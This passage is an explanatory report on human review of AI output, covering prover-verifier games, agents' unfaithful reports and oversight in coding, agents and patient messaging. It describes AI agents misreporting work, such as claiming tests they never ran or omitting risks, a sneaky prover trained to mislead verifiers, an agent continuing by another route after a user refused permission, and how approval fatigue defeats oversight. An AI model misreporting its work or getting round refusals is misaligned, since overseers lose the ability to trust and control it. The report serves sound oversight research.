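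The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from learning to accept anything that looks like a good solution. In an example from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it made Shawna five times Aliya's age instead of three times, and got 75 for the father. A verifier that checked only the arithmetic would have accepted this solution.

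Kirchner and colleagues then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. A model trained only to get the right answer came to write long and eventually almost unintelligible solutions. According to OpenAI, contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models. When the researchers trained with the prover-verifier game, contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those from the model before training, although the prover solved many more problems.

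In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the game lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, with the checkable model solving 60% of the problems and the model trained only for correctness solving 80%. OpenAI describes the checkable model's gain as half of the possible improvement, which implies a starting point of about 40%.

The game also produces a model that is good at misleading people. Contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this test had design flaws. The results also depend on the verifier's size. Training was unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller still, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

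The method's largest limitation is that it needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on school mathematics, where solutions are short and follow standard patterns. They hope that models trained on many such subjects would also write solutions that are easy to check when the answer isn't known, but they did not test this.

### Separating the answer from the account

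Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their prover lost accuracy because it had to work out its answer and justify it in the same text. They proposed training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution for the reader.

Kim and Lee built this with small open models. They first trained a solver for accuracy, then a "translator" to rewrite its solutions without changing the answers. The translator also had a "sneaky" role, arguing for wrong answers. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

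This removes the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check the translations more easily. They observed only that the text became shorter and better structured. Their comparison may also exaggerate the advantage, because the model in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof.

Other researchers have used a verifier after training as well as during it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 project by Amit and colleagues in which a fixed program queries the model about each answer before accepting it. This protects better than a learned verifier if someone can specify exactly what counts as a valid proof, which is rarely possible for an agent's report.

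A checkable solution may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite 2023 research showing that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. This may not matter in mathematics, because a valid proof establishes the answer however the model found it. But if an agent reports that it ran the tests, a clear argument can't substitute for having run them, so the reviewer needs a record that the agent didn't write.

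### Quotations, links and a second system

Designers can connect a report to such a record by requiring word-for-word quotations and having software confirm that each one appears in the source. They can also link each line of the report to the step it describes, or have a second system read the full record and write or check the report. The table applies these remedies to three faults described above.

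| Fault | Verified quotations | Links to steps | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports passing tests that it never ran | It has no test output to quote | It has no test run to link to | Could notice that the run is missing |
| The agent treats an unclear check as "all clean" | The quotation is genuine | The link leads to a real step | Could notice that the output doesn't support the claim |
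| The agent leaves out a compatibility risk | No claim to check | No claim to link | Could add the risk |

Verified quotations are the easiest protection against invention. They would have exposed any passage that Wen and colleagues' model made up and presented as a quotation, but not the real fragments it selected misleadingly. The evidence-only display that helped reviewers in the Google DeepMind study used quotations from web pages, which gives the approach some support, but no one has run a similar comparison with quotations from an agent's log.

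A quotation can help even when it doesn't prove the claim. If the "all clean" report had quoted the check's output, a knowledgeable reader could have seen that the agent was overinterpreting it. Yang and colleagues recommend that the agent also state, for each claim, which version it tested, under what conditions, and what it didn't check. They have not tested whether this improves reviewers' decisions.

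Links work best for claims about actions, such as editing a file. For a claim about an outcome, such as having fixed a bug, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking to the step that verified the outcome and marking the claim if no step did. Creating the links reliably is difficult. In their software, simple rules could handle only 45% of claims, and the model that handled most of the others found support too often. In a sample of 99 claims, it found support for 67%, while a person reading the same logs found support for 36%. Reviewers also have to follow the links, and some participants in the Magentic-UI studies didn't open relevant screenshots.

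A second system can restore some of what the first one omitted. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite agents' reports using the full record while keeping them about the same length. The share of questions that a reader could answer from the reports rose from 67% to about 75%. Telling the model which kinds of information reports usually lack helped further only when the reports could be longer. Adding an ordinary summary to the original reports barely changed the score, from 51.2% to 51.8%, but adding one that targeted the usual gaps raised it to 68.6%. The targeted summary was more than three times as long as the ordinary one, so a reviewer would need more time to read it.

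The second system can also check a report instead of rewriting it. Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record, guided by their list of common faults. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, the figures were 60% and 79%. The checker's accuracy therefore depends heavily on what it looks for. However, the researchers scored it against their own labels, which may share some of its errors.

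A checker's approval is a form of pre-interpretation too. The accuracy figures imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful and that the checker flagged about 460 claims in all. A reviewer who read only the flagged claims would have a fifth as many to examine but would miss about 60 unfaithful ones. Roughly one in 30 of the unflagged claims would be unfaithful, compared with one in five of all claims before checking. Whether the reviewer can skip the unflagged claims depends on how much harm a missed error would do, and a tick beside each one could make the reviewer more confident than the checker's accuracy justifies.

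## What has been observed where people review AI output at work

In most of the experiments described so far, people reviewed a few outputs over an hour or two, and the researchers knew which ones were wrong. At work, the queue of outputs can keep growing for months and reviewers form habits, but usually nobody knows how many errors they have missed. Workplace studies therefore provide much more evidence about how people review than about how well they do it. Most of these studies come from software development, where the tools record each review.

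### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the author merges them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's code repositories and AI-tool logs from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

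By April 2026, each active developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company's total had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
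| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment still rose by about two-thirds, while the number without one quadrupled and the number that no person reviewed at all rose about ninefold.

Reviewers may have approved some pull requests without comment because they were hurried. They had twice as many to read, and the median one had grown from 35 lines to 61. Other approvals may have been sound, since some code needs no comment and an AI reviewer may already have raised the obvious problems. Hurried checking could let more errors through. In the earlier example from the search model, halving the best checking time would raise the share of outputs that keep an error from 0.85% to 2.9%.

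He and colleagues looked for signs of such errors in the code's later history. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects.

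A revert happens only if someone notices the problem and decides to undo the whole change. If one escaped error in ten led to a revert, a rise in escaped errors from 0.85% to 2.9% would increase the revert share by only 0.2 percentage points. Less reassuringly, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The records don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

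Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer, and received about 9% more human comments. These comparisons depend on the company's label for AI-written changes, which it may have applied inconsistently.

### What reviewers say has changed

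Logs can't show whether a reviewer approved something quickly because it was good or because they were tired. At a large multinational software company, Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and received 2,590 usable survey responses in July and August 2026 (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). About 9% of the people they invited responded, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

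The table shows how respondents compared their experience with the time before AI-assisted coding. The rest reported no change.

| Experience | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 42% | 13% |
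| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

More than half of respondents (56%) said review drained them more than before, while 24% disagreed. The interviews suggest another reason review has become harder. Reviewers used to look less closely at code from colleagues with a good record, but they can no longer tell how much of it the colleague wrote or even read. One said every pull request now needs the same scrutiny as an intern's. An author's reputation had helped reviewers decide where to spend their time, much as a flag does, and AI has made it less informative.

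The growth in volume extends beyond one or two companies. In a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. For those with such signs, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

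Many reviewers now use AI to keep up. Of the respondents Newman and colleagues asked how they used AI, 79% had used it to understand a pull request, 46% to generate comments and choose which to post, and 23% to post unedited comments automatically. Most of those asked thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. Heavy workloads may have led them to adopt it. One interviewee said he had built a review agent for that reason.

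AI review also may not relieve an overloaded team. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, that adopted GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer with projects that did not, and found that maintainers' workload rose after adoption. One reason may be that the AI reviewer attracted more work. Human contributors submitted more pull requests at first, though later they submitted fewer than in the comparison projects. Submissions from bots grew in number and size.

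Surveys and interviews can show that errors get past reviewers, but not how often. One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have spoiled mail viewing for nearly every user. The team realised this only after merging the fix.

### How often people refuse an agent's requests

Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. Answering these requests is also a form of review, and a user can get hundreds of them in a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which draws on usage data from the company's coding agent, users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

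A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, while a permission request often shows only a command, which is close to a bare output. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a project's set-up script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Still, the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure attention alone, since people may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach.

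The same paper collected 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request hadn't included enough information for them to judge the action. Some cases involved both. The reports include only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often an approval leads to damage.

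People object much more often to an agent's results than to its individual actions. *SWE-chat* (2026) introduced the collection of coding sessions used in the studies of agents' reports. It found that users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Most of these objections were corrections after the agent had finished a turn. A user who approves nearly every command may therefore still be paying attention to the work.

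Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports, from usage logs, that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

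That is plausible, but the users who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Interruptions also don't always reflect careful monitoring. Users most often interrupted to provide missing context or a correction (32%), but the next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

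Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about how they review the agent's code and how they review the actions it asks to take. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, which is not significantly different. Reviewing the code can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

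Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. People who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check the approval requests they still received less closely.

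People who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve four types of risky action without looking closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a comparison gives people something concrete to check before they approve. It could equally be that cautious people tend both to inspect comparisons and to look closely at risky actions.

All these answers are self-reported, and the survey did not count harmful approvals. But it suggests that supervising an agent can be tiring even when the agent saves work. Half the respondents said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

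*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. Refusing may also seem pointless. One interviewee turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set.

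### A dangerous command planted among routine ones

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a bad request. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to work on coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

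Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. This drop comes much closer to measuring approval fatigue than any approval rate does, because the right answer was known.

Even so, the figure may not match what happens at work. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. The fall from 17% to 5% shows fatigue only if the timing of the dangerous command was unrelated to how a tester worked. People who click through requests quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner, and so be overrepresented among the later tests. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, and published the result when it announced that change.

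The testers noticed some of the danger, since they refused about one in seven dangerous requests, while ordinary users refuse only about 3% of all requests. But a safeguard that fails six times out of seven offers little protection, and the 97% approval rate among ordinary users could not have revealed this.

### Agents in other kinds of work

Less is known about how people review AI output outside coding. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 about 86 AI agent systems in use or on trial, in fields such as banking, technology and health care. People checked the outputs in 74% of the systems, although only 31 respondents answered that question. Of the 60 systems for which respondents gave a figure, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

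Agents have become more capable since then, so those limits may now be longer. The interviews are more useful for showing how teams choose what people see. Some teams used confidence-based routing, with a second model scoring each output. They also sent experts a random sample of the high-confidence outputs, which can reveal errors the routing misses.

Pan and colleagues recorded how teams checked their agents but did not measure how many errors the checks missed. In some fields, the teams themselves would struggle to measure this. Teams can run and test software, but an agent that handles insurance work may get no feedback until a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

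### AI drafts of replies to patients

Hospitals have begun to give doctors AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages. The doctor can send the draft, edit it or start again. The draft comes with no sources or flags, so the doctor has to check it against the patient's question and records.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes an observational study in a hospital outside the English-speaking world. Clinicians used the draft as a starting point for 58% of messages. Among those who kept more than a tenth of it, about 86% of the draft's words appeared in the final reply. They spent less time writing than clinicians who wrote from scratch or deleted nearly all the draft. But they spent longer reading, so their total time was about the same. The clinicians chose which drafts to keep, so some of the time saved in writing may reflect easier messages.

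A larger American study by Tai-Seale and colleagues found no saving in writing time either. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that the study examined 10,679 replies and compared doctors who had access to drafts with doctors who did not yet have access or never got it. With drafts, doctors spent longer reading, took about as long to reply, and sent longer messages. In the examples, they kept the draft's pleasantries and changed its substance, which at least suggests they were reading it.

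Other hospitals have had similar experiences. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In the trials with real patients, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. Time savings were inconsistent, yet many clinicians felt less burdened. Perceived workload and time spent can therefore differ, as they can for users of coding agents.

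Word overlap between the AI drafts and the replies doctors sent is a poor measure of whether doctors caught the errors. A doctor who changes "stop taking the tablets" to "keep taking the tablets" corrects a serious mistake but keeps three-quarters of the words. An overlap of 86% could come from good drafts with small corrections, or from poor drafts that tired doctors sent almost unchanged. Someone would have to compare the replies with the patients' records to tell which.

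### Automation bias in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since teaching people about automation bias did not reduce missed events in Skitka's flight simulator study. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

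### What approval rates hide

An approval rate can be high because the AI rarely makes mistakes or because reviewers rarely notice them. The table compares two imaginary offices that each review 1,000 outputs and, for simplicity, never reject a sound one.

| | Accurate AI, careful reviewers | Weaker AI, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an error | 30 | 200 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 100% | 15% |
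| Outputs approved | 970 | 970 |
| Escaped errors | 0 | 170 |

Both offices approve 97% of outputs. Review times wouldn't show whether reviewers check carefully, because good outputs are also quick to check. Asking the reviewers wouldn't show this either, because reviewers' confidence was a poor guide even in laboratory coding tasks with hidden defects.

One way to tell the offices apart is to plant known errors among the real outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. If the second office's reviewers caught 15 of 100 planted errors, their 3% rejection rate would imply that about 3 ÷ 0.15 = 20% of the AI's outputs contain errors. This estimate is rough because catching 15 of 100 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 9% to 24%, which puts the AI's error rate between about 13% and 35%.

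Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. The bugs inserted to train CriticGPT did not meet this condition. Planting also makes errors more common, and people tend to find more of what they see often, so the test may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in normal work. Someone has to remove every planted error before it does harm. Anthropic avoided that problem by changing only the words on the screen.

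The other way is to audit a random sample of the outputs reviewers approved. This counts real errors, so nobody has to guess what a realistic one looks like. A thorough audit of 100 approved outputs would find about 18 errors in the second office and none in the first. The auditor should not see the AI's explanation or verdict, since either could mislead them in the same way as the original reviewer.

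Audits need large samples when errors are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a workload in which 20 of every 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 would include about two defects, so missing one would lower the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The example concerns AI graders, but the arithmetic is the same for people. Auditors can find more defects by sampling doubtful items more heavily, but they then need to adjust the results for the uneven sampling.

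Small differences in review quality also take large samples to detect. If 0.85% of outputs still contained an error after review, an audit of 500 would find about four errors, compared with about 15 if the rate were 2.9%. In breast cancer screening, later diagnoses reveal some of the missed cases, but most offices have no equivalent and would have to pay someone to look for missed errors.

Either method could also test a display. For example, an organisation could randomly assign reviewers to see quotations alone or quotations with a verdict, give both groups the same planted errors, and compare how many each group catches. It should repeat the test after a few months, because the testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but fewer after answering 50 requests.
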